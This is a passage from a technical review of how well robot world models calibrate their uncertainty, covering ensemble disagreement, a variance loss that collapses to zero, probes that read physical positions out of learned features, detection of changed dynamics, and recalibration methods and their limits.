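In RWM-U, separate rollouts raised coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. The error-to-deviation ratio fell from 33 to roughly 2.4, which closed about three quarters of the gap between error and disagreement on a logarithmic scale. CRPS and log-likelihood also improved, so the higher coverage reflected better predictions overall and not just wider intervals. Singh's own five-headed models reached 42% coverage with separate rollouts on unseen episodes, and ensembles of three separately trained models reached 48%. An ensemble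 of five separately trained models reached 60%, though on only four trajectories.

PETS already lets its particles follow separate networks. RWM-U's code uses yet another scheme when it trains a policy: each imagined robot follows a single head. Singh did not test that scheme, so the 4.6% applies to the rollouts in the released evaluation and may not apply to those the policy learned from.

### A loss that drives the predicted variance to zero

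Each RWM-U head also predicts a variance, which is meant to describe randomness in the robot's motion. The RWM-U paper reports that this variance stays low and interprets that as a sign of little randomness. But the training loss would push the variance towards zero even if the motion were very random.

For each training example, the code draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian number, and takes its squared distance from the true value y. The average over the draws is

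E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + 2σ(μ − y)E[ε] + σ²E[ε²].

A standard Gaussian number has mean 0 and mean square 1, so E[ε] = 0 and E[ε²] = 1. This leaves

(μ − y)² + σ².

This is the improper score described in the section on scores, and it is smallest at σ = 0 whatever the data.

The Gaussian likelihood loss used in PETS, by contrast, is lowest when the predicted variance equals the mean squared error. If that error is 0.04, the likelihood loss is −2.22 at a variance of 0.04. It rises to −0.61 if the predicted variance is a quarter of the correct value and to −1.58 if it is four times the correct value. The sampled loss is 0.08 at the correct variance and 0.04 at zero, so it favours overconfident predictions.

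Singh tested both losses on artificial data whose noise was known and varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the sampled loss, the predicted deviation was 22 times too small and did not follow the changes in noise. With the likelihood loss, it was within about 2% of the right level on average. On the released robot model, the heads' predicted deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error at one step and 11,683 times smaller over 100 steps.

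Changing the loss was not enough to make this deviation usable on the robot data. In Singh's rebuilt models, the likelihood loss raised one-step coverage from 12% to 43%, but coverage over 100 steps reached only 10%. The predicted deviation also stayed nearly the same for every input, so it could not separate easy steps from hard ones. The faulty sampled loss seems to be uncommon. Of the 13 public code bases descended from PETS that Singh inspected, ten have this kind of variance output, but only one offers the option of training it with that loss.

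RWM-U's penalty uses only the disagreement between the heads. The code also computes the collapsed variance but doesn't give it to the policy. This variance does not explain the 4.6% coverage. The ensemble's total deviation, which includes both quantities, would be fairer to use in a calibration test, but adding the variance would change almost nothing because at one step it is about 220 times smaller than the disagreement.

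### Rescaling the disagreement at each horizon

No single factor can calibrate the disagreement at every horizon, so Singh fitted a separate factor for each. For a given horizon, the evaluator divides each error up to that step by the corresponding disagreement and finds the value that 68% of these ratios stay below. Multiplying the disagreement by that value gives 68% coverage on the data used for the fit, so the correction must be tested on other data.

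Singh fitted the factors for the released model on nine episodes, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every episode had been the test episode. One-deviation coverage came within ten percentage points of the target at all six horizons tested. The average CRPS over 100 steps fell from 0.66 to 0.58, but two-deviation coverage stayed below its target because large errors were still too common.

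The released model may have trained on all ten episodes, which weakens this result. Singh's own models gave a stricter test, on episodes used neither to train the model nor to fit the correction. Each check applied one factor to one piece of test data at one horizon, and only 72 of 180 checks met the criterion for calibration. Yet coverage for all the test data together was 67% over 100 steps, almost exactly on target, because intervals that were too wide on some trajectories offset intervals that were too narrow on others. This offsetting doesn't help a planner that relies on one particular rollout.

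Factors fitted on one model did not carry over to another, so each new model needs its own. Within a single step, they also don't change which predictions rank as more uncertain, because they multiply every predicted uncertainty by the same number. For models that predict future video frames, *Learning to Be Uncertain* instead proposes a training loss that encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon. The variance can grow and still be the wrong size, so such a model needs the same coverage test. Recalibration methods in general, including conformal methods that guarantee a level of coverage under certain conditions, depend on how closely the data used for fitting resemble the data in later use.

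### Counting independent trajectories

A long recording provides less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because errors carry over from step to step and a stumble affects many joints at once. RWM-U's coverage over 100 steps was 4.6%, calculated from 90,000 comparisons (20 trajectories × 100 steps × 45 state variables). If these were independent, the 95% interval would extend only 0.14 percentage points either side of 4.6%. To allow for the dependence, Singh drew whole trajectories at random with replacement and recomputed coverage thousands of times. The resulting interval is 4.1% to 5.1%, more than three times as wide.

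Overlapping trajectories cause the same problem. One of Singh's early analyses used 3,200 trajectories cut from data that contained only four independent ones. The worst 5% accounted for 93% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches that the sampling had picked repeatedly. Singh withdrew the affected claims and now reports the number of independent trajectories beside every interval.

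Even a perfectly consistent result on four trajectories proves little. If two methods are equally good, and each trajectory is equally likely to favour either, all four will favour the same method one time in eight. Ten trajectories would all agree only about once in 500 times. Small samples can also hide a real effect. On four trajectories, the released model's disagreement at the first step correlated positively with error in 23 of the 45 state variables, no better than chance. On all 20 trajectories, it correlated positively in 44.

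Two trajectories from the same episode may not be fully independent either, because both come from one continuous run of the robot. When Singh resampled whole episodes instead, the interval for one correlation between disagreement and error widened by 27%, but no conclusion changed.

### Recording what the model trained on

The release does not document which data the RWM-U model was trained on. Singh looked for indirect evidence by comparing errors on different episodes. A rebuilt model had a one-step error of 0.075 on the eight episodes used to train it and 0.12 on the two held out from training. The released model's errors on the same two groups were 0.083 and 0.085. These similar errors are consistent with the released model having been trained on either all ten episodes or none of them.

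Testing Singh's own ensembles on their training data made no clear difference at one step, but it lowered the error-to-deviation ratio by about 35% over 100 steps. If the released model did train on these episodes and behaves the same way, its disagreement would understate its error even more on new episodes. An earlier comparison on only four trajectories had shown worse calibration on the training data at one step, but this difference disappeared with 20 trajectories.

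### From one robot's data to a policy

These measurements come from one simulated robot with one gait on flat ground, and the episodes differ mainly in the speed and direction the robot had to follow. The causes are likely to apply more widely than the numbers, because the sampled loss pushes any model trained with it toward predicting zero variance, and any ensemble that restarts from its average at each step loses the disagreement its members had built up. Finding out whether another model also needs a factor of 31 over 100 steps requires testing that model.

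Singh's first tests involved no policy training, but the follow-up did. It suggests that a penalty weight λ that works for one model may not suit another. Disagreement between the heads averaged 0.46 while a policy supplied by RWM-U's designers walked inside the released model. In models Singh trained from scratch, the average was between 1.08 and 2.04. With the same penalty weight, a policy trained in one of these models learned to end its imagined episodes at once, because the penalty for continuing outweighed any reward for walking. Average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1.

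Singh traces part of this failure to two design mistakes, poor scaling of the state variables and too little training, so the penalty alone doesn't explain it. Singh has not yet tested whether a calibrated penalty would change which policies walk.

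## Testing models that predict in a learned feature space

Singh's robot models predict physical quantities such as joint speeds, so their errors have physical units. The errors of models that work from camera images often don't. A neural network, the encoder, first turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The dynamics model then predicts the next image's features from the current features and the action. DINO-WM, a world model for robot planning, turns each image into 98,304 numbers. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual next image, and ensemble disagreement is the spread between several predicted sets of features. Neither number measures how many centimetres a block is from its predicted position.

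Prediction error in feature space can be large even when nothing physically unexpected has happened. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) changed the colours in DINO-WM's images while keeping the simulator's state fixed. This raised the prediction error by 0.050 on average, while giving the model the opposite of the true action raised it by only 0.003.

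Feature error can also be small when the physics is impossible. In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at platform height or keep falling. In both settings, the video model V-JEPA2-G had a higher average error when the ball stopped. The error should be higher when the ball stops over the opening, because a ball can't stop in mid-air. But with the platform, the error was lower when the ball fell through solid material than when it landed.

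Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a failure that a feature-space score would have missed in three versions of LeWorldModel, another image-based world model, on a simulated cheetah. When an action changed, the predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that encodes the cheetah's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. The predicted effects on speed were less accurate than predicting no effect.

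### Reading positions out of the features

The usual remedy is a probe, a small regressor that maps features to physical quantities and is used only for evaluation. The evaluator records images in a simulator together with the true position of each object, runs the images through the encoder, and trains the probe to recover the positions. The evaluator can then apply the probe to predicted features and compare the resulting positions with the true ones from the simulator.

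The probe itself makes errors. Suppose a block is at 100 mm, and the probe gives 104 mm from the features of the real image and 110 mm from the predicted features. The raw error is 10 mm, but the probe is off by 4 mm even on the real features. The difference between the two readings is 6 mm, which excludes any bias the probe has in both. It still includes errors that the probe makes only on predicted features, which may look unlike the real ones it was trained on.

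Khan and Šiljak report all three of these quantities for their probe, and their results show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The probe's median error for the position of a block, in images 512 pixels wide, was 2.7 pixels on held-out recordings, 4.8 pixels in the live simulations they used for their main tests, and 16.6 pixels by the 50th step of long rollouts.

This check changed the conclusion of one experiment, in which Khan and Šiljak raised the friction between a pusher and a block from 0 to 2. The model's raw error seemed to rise by 8%, but the probe's error rose by the same factor. The difference between the two readings fell by 18%, so Khan and Šiljak do not count this experiment as evidence.

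Vakalis makes two checks before interpreting any prediction. The probe must recover the quantity from real images it did not train on, and it must detect the real change in that quantity when the action changes. A probe can pass the first check and fail the second, because the effect of one action over a few steps may be smaller than the probe's error. For three runs of another world model, TD-MPC2, no combination of run and test data passed both checks, so Vakalis draws no conclusion about whether those models predict the effects of actions correctly.

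Outside a simulator, an evaluator needs another source of true positions, such as motion capture. For models that generate video, *CaliBench* (2026) avoids this need by scoring outcomes visible in the video, such as which face a die shows. It compares how often each outcome appears across 32 generated videos with how often it should appear. The six models it tested tended to produce only a few of the possible outcomes.

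Comparing feature error with image quality is easier than comparing it with a physical measurement, but it isn't a substitute. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.73 between feature error and LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two images look. But two images can look alike even if a gripper holds a piece of fruit in one and has just missed it in the other.

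### Three predictors and a T-shaped block

Khan and Šiljak used a probe to test whether disagreement in DINO-WM tracks physical error, which to their knowledge nobody had done for this kind of model. Their task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block around a simulated table. The encoder, DINOv2, is a general-purpose image network that stays frozen while the dynamics model is trained.

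DINO-WM's predictor outputs a single set of features with no variance. To get an uncertainty estimate, Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on resampled sets of 4,000 episodes and measured the spread between their outputs. Each predictor receives three frames of history, with the image features, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action for each frame. It isn't given the block's position or motion, so it has to infer them from the images.

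They tested these predictors in two modes. In monitoring, a predictor receives the last three real frames and predicts one step ahead. In an imagined rollout, the kind a planner uses, it receives the first frame and a list of actions, then predicts up to 50 steps using its own predictions as input.

In familiar conditions, disagreement helped identify inaccurate one-step predictions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it detected the worst quarter of predictions at each step with an AUC of 0.80. This was partly because fast-moving blocks produce both more disagreement and more error. Among predictions with similar block movement, the correlation was still 0.41.

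In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Starting from three real frames instead of one made no difference at any horizon. The correlation was higher when Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps, but a step counter ranked the pooled errors just as well, which was not the case for Singh's robot model.

Disagreement also ranked predictions by feature error much better than by physical error. An evaluator without a probe would therefore have overestimated how well disagreement indicated errors in the block's predicted position.

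### A slippery floor and a change of light

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through a rollout. For each change they ran 200 pairs of rollouts with the same starting state and actions, one with the change and one without. They ran these tests only in monitoring mode because an imagined rollout cannot respond to a later change in the floor. Its predictions depend only on the first frame and the actions, which are the same for both rollouts in a pair.

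| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

*Average ratio to the same rollout without the change, from Khan and Šiljak.*

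On the slippery floor, the model's error almost tripled while its disagreement fell by about a quarter. The probe doesn't explain the larger error, because the difference between its two readings rose even more, by a factor of 3.04. The lighting change left the simulated motion identical, yet it raised disagreement more than any physical change did. Measured error rose 4% under the new lighting, which the paper attributes to the probe misreading the relit images.

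The ratio of 1.00 for the shove was certain in advance, because no model could have predicted the shove and the predictors' input did not yet include it. The measurement two steps later is informative because the input then showed the displaced block. By that point, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal level.

Changes in the block's speed could distort these comparisons, because disagreement tends to rise with movement. On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far per step, which should have raised disagreement. But when Khan and Šiljak sorted the steps into five groups by distance moved, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in every group, at 0.55 to 0.86 times its normal level.

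Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found the same link with movement in three other uncertainty signals, including the variation between predictions made from different random seeds. After they divided each signal by the average movement in the task, the signals had rank correlations of about 0.80 with the error in generated images, over 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 training tasks. This is a strong result for familiar tasks, although some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between tasks. This evaluation didn't cover changes to a task's physics.

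### Removing motion from the input

Disagreement may not have risen on the slippery floor because the encoder lost the information that the block was sliding, or because the predictors received that information and did not use it. To test the first possibility, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to tell normal from slippery floors using the same three frames of features. It reached an AUC of 0.77, so the features contain some evidence of the change. They acknowledge that the classifier may have relied partly on where the block ended up rather than on how it moved.

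To test the second possibility, they left the current frame and the actions in the predictors' input unchanged but replaced the two earlier frames. In the static version, both were copies of the current frame, so the input showed no motion. In the swapped version, both came from a different rollout. The test covered 40 rollouts, using the three new predictors and the original DINO-WM predictor that its developers released.

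Removing the block's motion hardly changed the predictions on the slippery floor, even though the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames. The original predictor's feature error fell by 2.5%, and the new predictors' errors rose by 2% to 3%. Measured in pixels, the original predictor's error changed by −0.10, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.03.

Swapping in frames from another rollout raised the feature error by 6% to 65%, so the predictors use the earlier frames. But they seem to use them for what the scene contains and hardly at all for how the block is moving. Disagreement also rose more with the swapped frames (24% to 28%) than without motion (about 5%).

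Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine what happens next. The floor also never changed during training. A predictor could therefore do well without using the block's motion, and none of the three learned to use it.

Suppose the block is sliding 15 pixels per step after the pusher has let go. Three predictors that don't use its motion might predict movements of −1, 0 and 1 pixels. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.8 pixels, because each predictor expects the block to stay almost where it is, but their average is wrong by 15 pixels.

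This explains why disagreement doesn't rise, but not why it falls. It may fall because a block that has slid away from the pusher resembles an easy case from training, where a block out of reach always stayed still. Khan and Šiljak did record lower disagreement when the block moved less, but they did not test this explanation for the slippery floor.

They also argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, since predictors that all ignore the block's motion can't disagree about its consequences. This seems right for predictors that differ only in their starting weights or training samples. It is less certain for ensembles with different encoders or architectures, some of which might learn to use motion. They list testing such ensembles as future work. Training on floors with varying friction would probably help with slippery floors, but the model could still fail when something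 else changes, such as the block's weight.

### Three undertrained predictors

The ensemble is the weakest part of this study. Its predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the original predictor, on 21% as many episodes. Their feature errors on held-out data were between 0.070 and 0.076, compared with 0.032 for the original. Disagreement usually shrinks with more training, so the level of disagreement and the alarm rates could be quite different in a fully trained ensemble.

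Khan and Šiljak reply that their main results are ratios between paired rollouts, in which a uniform change of level cancels out. They also found that the original predictor did not use the block's motion. This supports their explanation, but the original is a single network with no disagreement to measure, so it can't confirm that disagreement would fall to 0.77 in a fully trained ensemble.

The study covers only one model and one task, in a simulator without randomness. It also uses only three predictors, but this seems to matter less, since every pair of them led to the same conclusions. The probe's typical error of 4.8 pixels is large compared with the model's 7.9, so the paired comparisons are more reliable than the absolute errors.

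### Unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics

An input is unfamiliar if the training data contain few similar states or actions, for example when a pendulum spins faster than in any recorded trial. The dynamics have changed if a familiar state and action now lead to a different result, for example because the pendulum's bearing has rusted. The angle, speed and torque may still be within the recorded range, in which case five networks trained before the bearing rusted will agree on the old prediction and all be wrong.

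Statisticians call an unfamiliar input covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed, but the rule that gives the outcome, p(y | x), has not. Changed dynamics are a concept shift, in which p(y | x) changes. Ensemble disagreement can respond to covariate shift, but it responds to concept shift only if the change also makes the inputs look unfamiliar to the predictors. (The rusty bearing suggests that models of a physical state can have this problem too, but Khan and Šiljak don't claim that penalties such as MOPO's fail.)

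*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives a second example with a different kind of model. A simulated car steers around obstacles, and in one zone it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. Their test includes the safety filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which treats states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe. The disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the fast zone than outside. This is a case study from a paper presenting a rival method, but it fits the result from Push-T.

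The same filter did better when the action was unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal tested it on a real arm holding a tomato in a dustpan, replaying recordings in which the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out. The filter prevented many of these failures, apparently because it detected that the jerk was unlike the actions in the training data. In a more complex simulated task, the filter raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled.

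Tests of image-based models often change only the input. Mei and colleagues trained a video model to output a confidence estimate for each small part of a frame. They tested it on a real robot with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper attachments, choosing attachments that would not noticeably alter the robot's dynamics. The model's confidence was lower in the parts of the video that it predicted wrongly. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't show how the confidence estimates would respond to changed dynamics, such as those of a slippery floor.

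Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a separate network to DINO-WM to steer plans away from unfamiliar predicted states. Because this network measures how familiar a predicted state looks, it needs to be tested with changed dynamics before anyone relies on it to detect such changes.

An evaluator can separate the effects of appearance and physics by running each test with neither changed, with only the appearance changed, with only the physics changed, and with both changed. Measuring the physical error in each version shows whether a rise in the uncertainty estimate comes with a rise in error or only with a change in appearance.

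### Errors observed after the event

A robot can also compare each prediction with the image that then arrives. In Push-T, this observed feature error did rise, 2.08-fold on the slippery floor and 5.08-fold at the moment of the shove. A threshold on the error that gave false alarms in 5% of normal rollouts detected 85% of the shoves. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) had already used prediction errors to build a detector of changed dynamics, and provided benchmarks for testing it. Cao and Bansal use conformal methods to turn observed errors into a safety margin.

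The observed error is available only after the robot has acted, so a planner can't use it to decide which of several imagined rollouts to distrust. A high error also doesn't by itself show that something physical has gone wrong. In Hristov and colleagues' experiment with the falling ball, a threshold set on separate scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible videos. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place, but Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes raise it too.

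### Disagreement away from the training data

Disagreement can be a poor guide to prediction error even when the dynamics stay the same. On the simulated cheetah, Vakalis tested five predictors that use frozen DINOv2 features, as the Push-T predictors do. On data from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (interval −0.029 to 0.080). A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and disagreement ranked errors less well as either became less like the training data.

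This can still be consistent with disagreement responding to unfamiliar inputs, because disagreement could be high for nearly all random actions without showing which of them lead to the largest errors. Such disagreement would be enough to flag unfamiliar situations, but not to help a planner choose between unfamiliar actions.

These correlations are also with feature error, which may be a poor substitute for physical error. The same five predictors captured almost none of the effect of actions on the cheetah's speed, with an R² between −0.005 and 0.064, where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly as good as predicting no effect. The probe reached about 0.39 on the real images, so the information was partly available. A correlation of 0.678 with feature error therefore doesn't show that disagreement would rank errors in speed equally well.

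Vakalis then tried to improve the estimate by adding a measure of how far each case lies from the training data. The combined score gave equal weight to this distance and to the percentile rank of the disagreement. It raised the overall rank correlation by 0.024 on the five predictors used to develop it. Vakalis then applied the score to two other families of models without readjusting it.

| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
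|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

*Rank correlation with prediction error for three runs of each model, from Vakalis.*

The correction made the ranking slightly worse in both families, and the intervals for both declines exclude zero. These results come from one task and one fixed way of combining the scores, so a different weighting might work. Still, this correction, like Singh's rescaling factors, did not carry over to other models. Disagreement alone remained informative in both families, but much more so for TD-MPC2.

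### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines another way recurrent models can fail. It studies the type of model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. These models learn their own features instead of using a frozen encoder. Berger and colleagues trained five models on each of four simulated tasks, with an ensemble of five extra predictors to measure disagreement. They also trained a decoder alongside the world model to read body positions from the features. Unlike a separate probe, this decoder could have changed the features, but adding it made almost no difference to the agent's performance.

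For each trained model, Berger and colleagues ran imagined rollouts of 50 steps from the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement (familiar states) and the ten with the highest (unfamiliar states). They then applied the same actions in the simulator and measured the physical error, the difference in body positions. This error grew in both groups, but disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states and quickly fell to the same level in rollouts from unfamiliar ones.

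Some of that fall is expected, because the starting states were the most extreme ones available and later states were likely to be more ordinary. This can't explain why the error grew without any rise in disagreement, which also happened from familiar starts. The decoder is also an unlikely cause, because the decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts when the model received a real image at every step.

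Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards regions of feature space that are common in the training data, where the predictors agree even if the real robot would be somewhere else. For instance, if a simulated robot is about to fall, the model might gradually return to predicting normal running. When they projected the features onto a plane, rollouts from unfamiliar starts did move towards the common paths. They describe these plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

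The drift may also make policies look better than they are. A trained agent spends much of its time in states with high reward, so a rollout that returns to common states will often predict high reward. In these experiments, imagined rollouts consistently predicted more reward than the same actions produced in the simulator.

Khan and Šiljak did not see this pattern in Push-T. Disagreement rose roughly linearly over 50 imagined steps, even as it became worse at ranking the errors. Vakalis found that predicted features moved towards the training data, but the results did not meet all the preset criteria for an attractor. The three studies use different models and tasks, so they don't show which difference is responsible for the different results.

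Either pattern would cause problems for a planner that ends rollouts when disagreement passes a threshold. If disagreement shrinks as a rollout drifts, the planner may never end a rollout that has become very inaccurate. If disagreement grows steadily in every rollout, the planner will eventually end them all, including the accurate ones.

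## Correcting a model's uncertainty and testing it again

When a direct test shows that a model's predicted probabilities don't match how often outcomes occur, an evaluator can often correct them without retraining the model. Recalibration fits a correction to recorded transitions and applies it to every later prediction. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) introduced a version for numerical predictions, and Malik and colleagues (2019) applied it to dynamics models.

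### Fitting the correction

1. Split the recorded transitions into a training set, a calibration set and a test set.
2. Fit the dynamics model to the training set.
3. For each calibration transition and each state variable, compute F(x), the probability that the model gave to values up to the true next value x.
4. For each probability p, find the fraction of calibration transitions with F(x) ≤ p.
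5. Fit an increasing function R that turns each p into that fraction, with a separate R for each state variable.
6. Replace F with R(F) in every new prediction.
7. Score the model on the test set with and without the correction.

For the fifth step, Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. In their robot experiments, Malik and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead and refit it after every trial.

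Suppose ten calibration transitions of the pendulum give F(x) values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.09, 0.22, 0.40, 0.60, 0.78, 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99 for the angular velocity. The model's central 80% interval runs from F = 0.1 to F = 0.9, but only four of the ten values lie in that range, so the predicted distributions are too narrow. The function R maps the lowest value to 0.1, the next to 0.2, and so on up to 1. Since R(0.01) = 0.1 and R(0.98) = 0.9, the corrected 80% interval runs from the 1% quantile to the 98% quantile of the model's original distribution. For a predicted velocity of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval widens from 1.87–2.13 to 1.77–2.21.

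With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the calibration loss on these ten transitions falls from 0.13 to zero. R passes through these ten points by construction, so the loss would be zero even if the correction worked badly on new data, and only the test set can show whether it works.

Kuleshov and colleagues also advise using separate data for each purpose, although in their own experiments they fitted the correction to the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Fitting it to the training data is risky for a dynamics model, because the model's errors are usually smaller there than elsewhere. When data are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest dividing the data into several parts, training a model on all but one part, fitting that model's correction to the part left out, repeating this for each part, and averaging the models' outputs.

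*Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses a "calibration" set to choose between two dynamics models, not to correct their uncertainty. The set is 10% of the first 10,000 transitions. The paper's "calibration risk" is the prediction error of each model's mean and doesn't depend on the model's stated uncertainty. The paper describes its separate confidence weight as "a learned ranking signal, not a calibrated probability".

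### What a single correction cannot repair

If all predictions are Gaussian, R multiplies the width of all intervals at a given level by the same factor, so it corrects the scale of the uncertainty estimates but not their ranking.

With enough data, R would fully correct the invented model B from the section on scores, but not model A, which predicted the same deviation for easy and hard transitions. Model A's overall coverage would become right at every level, but its coverage within each group would still be wrong. Testing coverage within groups is therefore even more important for a recalibrated model than for an uncorrected one, because a recalibrated model can pass the overall test even when its coverage within groups is wrong.

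Malik and colleagues mention a related failure, in which the predictions come from different families of distributions and the corrected intervals are calibrated but wide. They also correct each state variable separately, which leaves out any dependence between variables, such as the correlated errors in the robot arm's joints from the earlier example.

*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) makes the correction depend on the situation, meaning the starting state, the current state and the step number. It stores 2,000 past situations together with the errors a dynamics model made in them. For a new prediction, a network retrieves errors from similar situations, and their spread sets the width of the interval. The intervals can therefore narrow again late in a rollout if past errors in similar situations were small.

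Shahid and Fleming measured calibration directly, on rollouts of five simulated systems at three noise levels each. HopCast's average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for an ensemble that propagates particles as PETS does. But HopCast was worse at all three noise levels on one system, a simple model of a nerve cell. It also can't give calibrated intervals beyond the length of the rollouts it learned from. For four control tasks, Shahid and Fleming report only returns.

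### Bandits, groceries and a running robot

Kuleshov and colleagues first tested recalibration on ordinary prediction problems. It lowered a neural network's calibration loss on all eight standard datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017, and helped a linear model on six. They also had an agent order a perishable grocery item for four stores, using forecasts of daily sales. The agent earned an average of $61,690 with recalibrated forecasts and $60,894 with an ensemble. They give no figure for the same network without recalibration, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from recalibration.

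Malik and colleagues made that comparison on three kinds of task. The first was a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options and receives its reward. Choices don't affect later rounds, so the agent predicts rewards and needs no dynamics model. It picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Recalibration made no significant difference on synthetic data that fitted the agent's linear model. It raised the total reward on four real datasets, most sharply on census data, from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200.

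The second task extended the grocery problem to the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Each day the agent compared 5,000 random order plans for the next five days and placed the first order from the best plan. Its reward was minus the number of units wasted or out of stock.

| | Original forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | Simple ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 3,148 | 7,466 | 13,699 |
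| Unmet demand | 17,358 | 9,327 | 11,817 |
| Reward | −20,506 | −16,793 | −25,516 |

*Results of the inventory task, averaged over ten trials, from Malik and colleagues. The simple rule keeps stock at 1.5 times expected demand.*

The paper's text gives the improvement as 14%, but it is 18% when calculated from these rewards. The wasted and missing units add up to the stated reward in every column, so the table is probably right. With recalibrated forecasts, the agent ordered more, wasted more than twice as much and nearly halved the unmet demand. This would make sense if the original forecasts understated the chance of high demand, but Malik and colleagues report no calibration score for those forecasts.

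For the third task, they added the correction to Chua and colleagues' ensemble and tested it on three simulated control problems. On the half-cheetah, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known return after about 180,000 steps, half the data that the leading method needed. On the other two problems, it did at least as well as the uncorrected agent. The reward curves, like those of Chua and colleagues, show only the highest reward so far, averaged over ten trials.

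Most of this evidence concerns return rather than calibration. The direct evidence on calibration consists of reliability curves for one bandit dataset and a plot of one-step predictions for a cart-pole system. In the plot, the recalibrated model has narrower intervals than the original model in early trials, but the two are nearly the same later. This suggests that the ensemble overstated its uncertainty when data were scarce. But Malik and colleagues also describe the corrected predictions as more accurate, so a higher return could come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. They report no calibration score for the half-cheetah, where recalibration helped most.

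### Does a calibrated model give the right value?

Malik and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. In an environment with discrete states, a policy has the same value under the true dynamics as under any calibrated dynamics. The proof rests on a lemma about averages. Let Q(Y | X) be a calibrated model of an outcome Y given an input X. Then for any function G,

E[G(Y)] under the true distribution = E[G(Y)] when X comes from the data and Y from Q(Y | X).

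An invented example shows how little this requires. A pendulum is upright or down at each step, with a reward of 1 for upright and 0 for down. Whatever its current state, a push to the right leaves it upright 90% of the time and a push to the left 30% of the time. A policy that picks the direction by tossing a coin therefore leaves it upright 60% of the time. A model that ignores the action and always predicts a 60% chance of upright is calibrated on this policy's data, because its prediction matches how often the pendulum is upright. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model also gives the policy its correct value, 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

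The same model is useless for choosing which way to push, because it assigns a value of 6 to both always pushing right and always pushing left. The true values are 9 for right and 3 for left.

The example does not contradict the theorem, because the proof in the paper's appendix requires calibration on the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits in the long run. The theorem in the main text omits this condition. The 60% forecast is calibrated for the coin-tossing policy but not for a policy that always pushes right. To compare policies, a planner would need a model calibrated for each of them, including those it has never tried, and recalibration on data from past trials doesn't provide such a model.

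The theorem also concerns an average over all the states a policy visits. When reward depends only on the state, as in the proof, this average is the mean reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A calibrated model reproduces it because the lemma guarantees the right share of time in each state. A planner needs a more specific quantity, the value of each action from the current state.

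Malik and colleagues acknowledge that calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, but they hold that it matters much more than sharpness. The pendulum is a counterexample, because a second model that predicts 99% for a right push and 10% for a left push is miscalibrated for both, yet always chooses to push right. They concede in their discussion of limitations that an uncalibrated model may still be effective if it ranks the agent's actions correctly by expected reward.

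### Conformal bounds

Recalibration gives correct frequencies only with unlimited data. Conformal methods guarantee a level of coverage from a finite calibration set, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use a conformal method to decide when an agent should act on its world model's predictions. They bound the error e in the predicted advantage of a new behaviour over the agent's current one.

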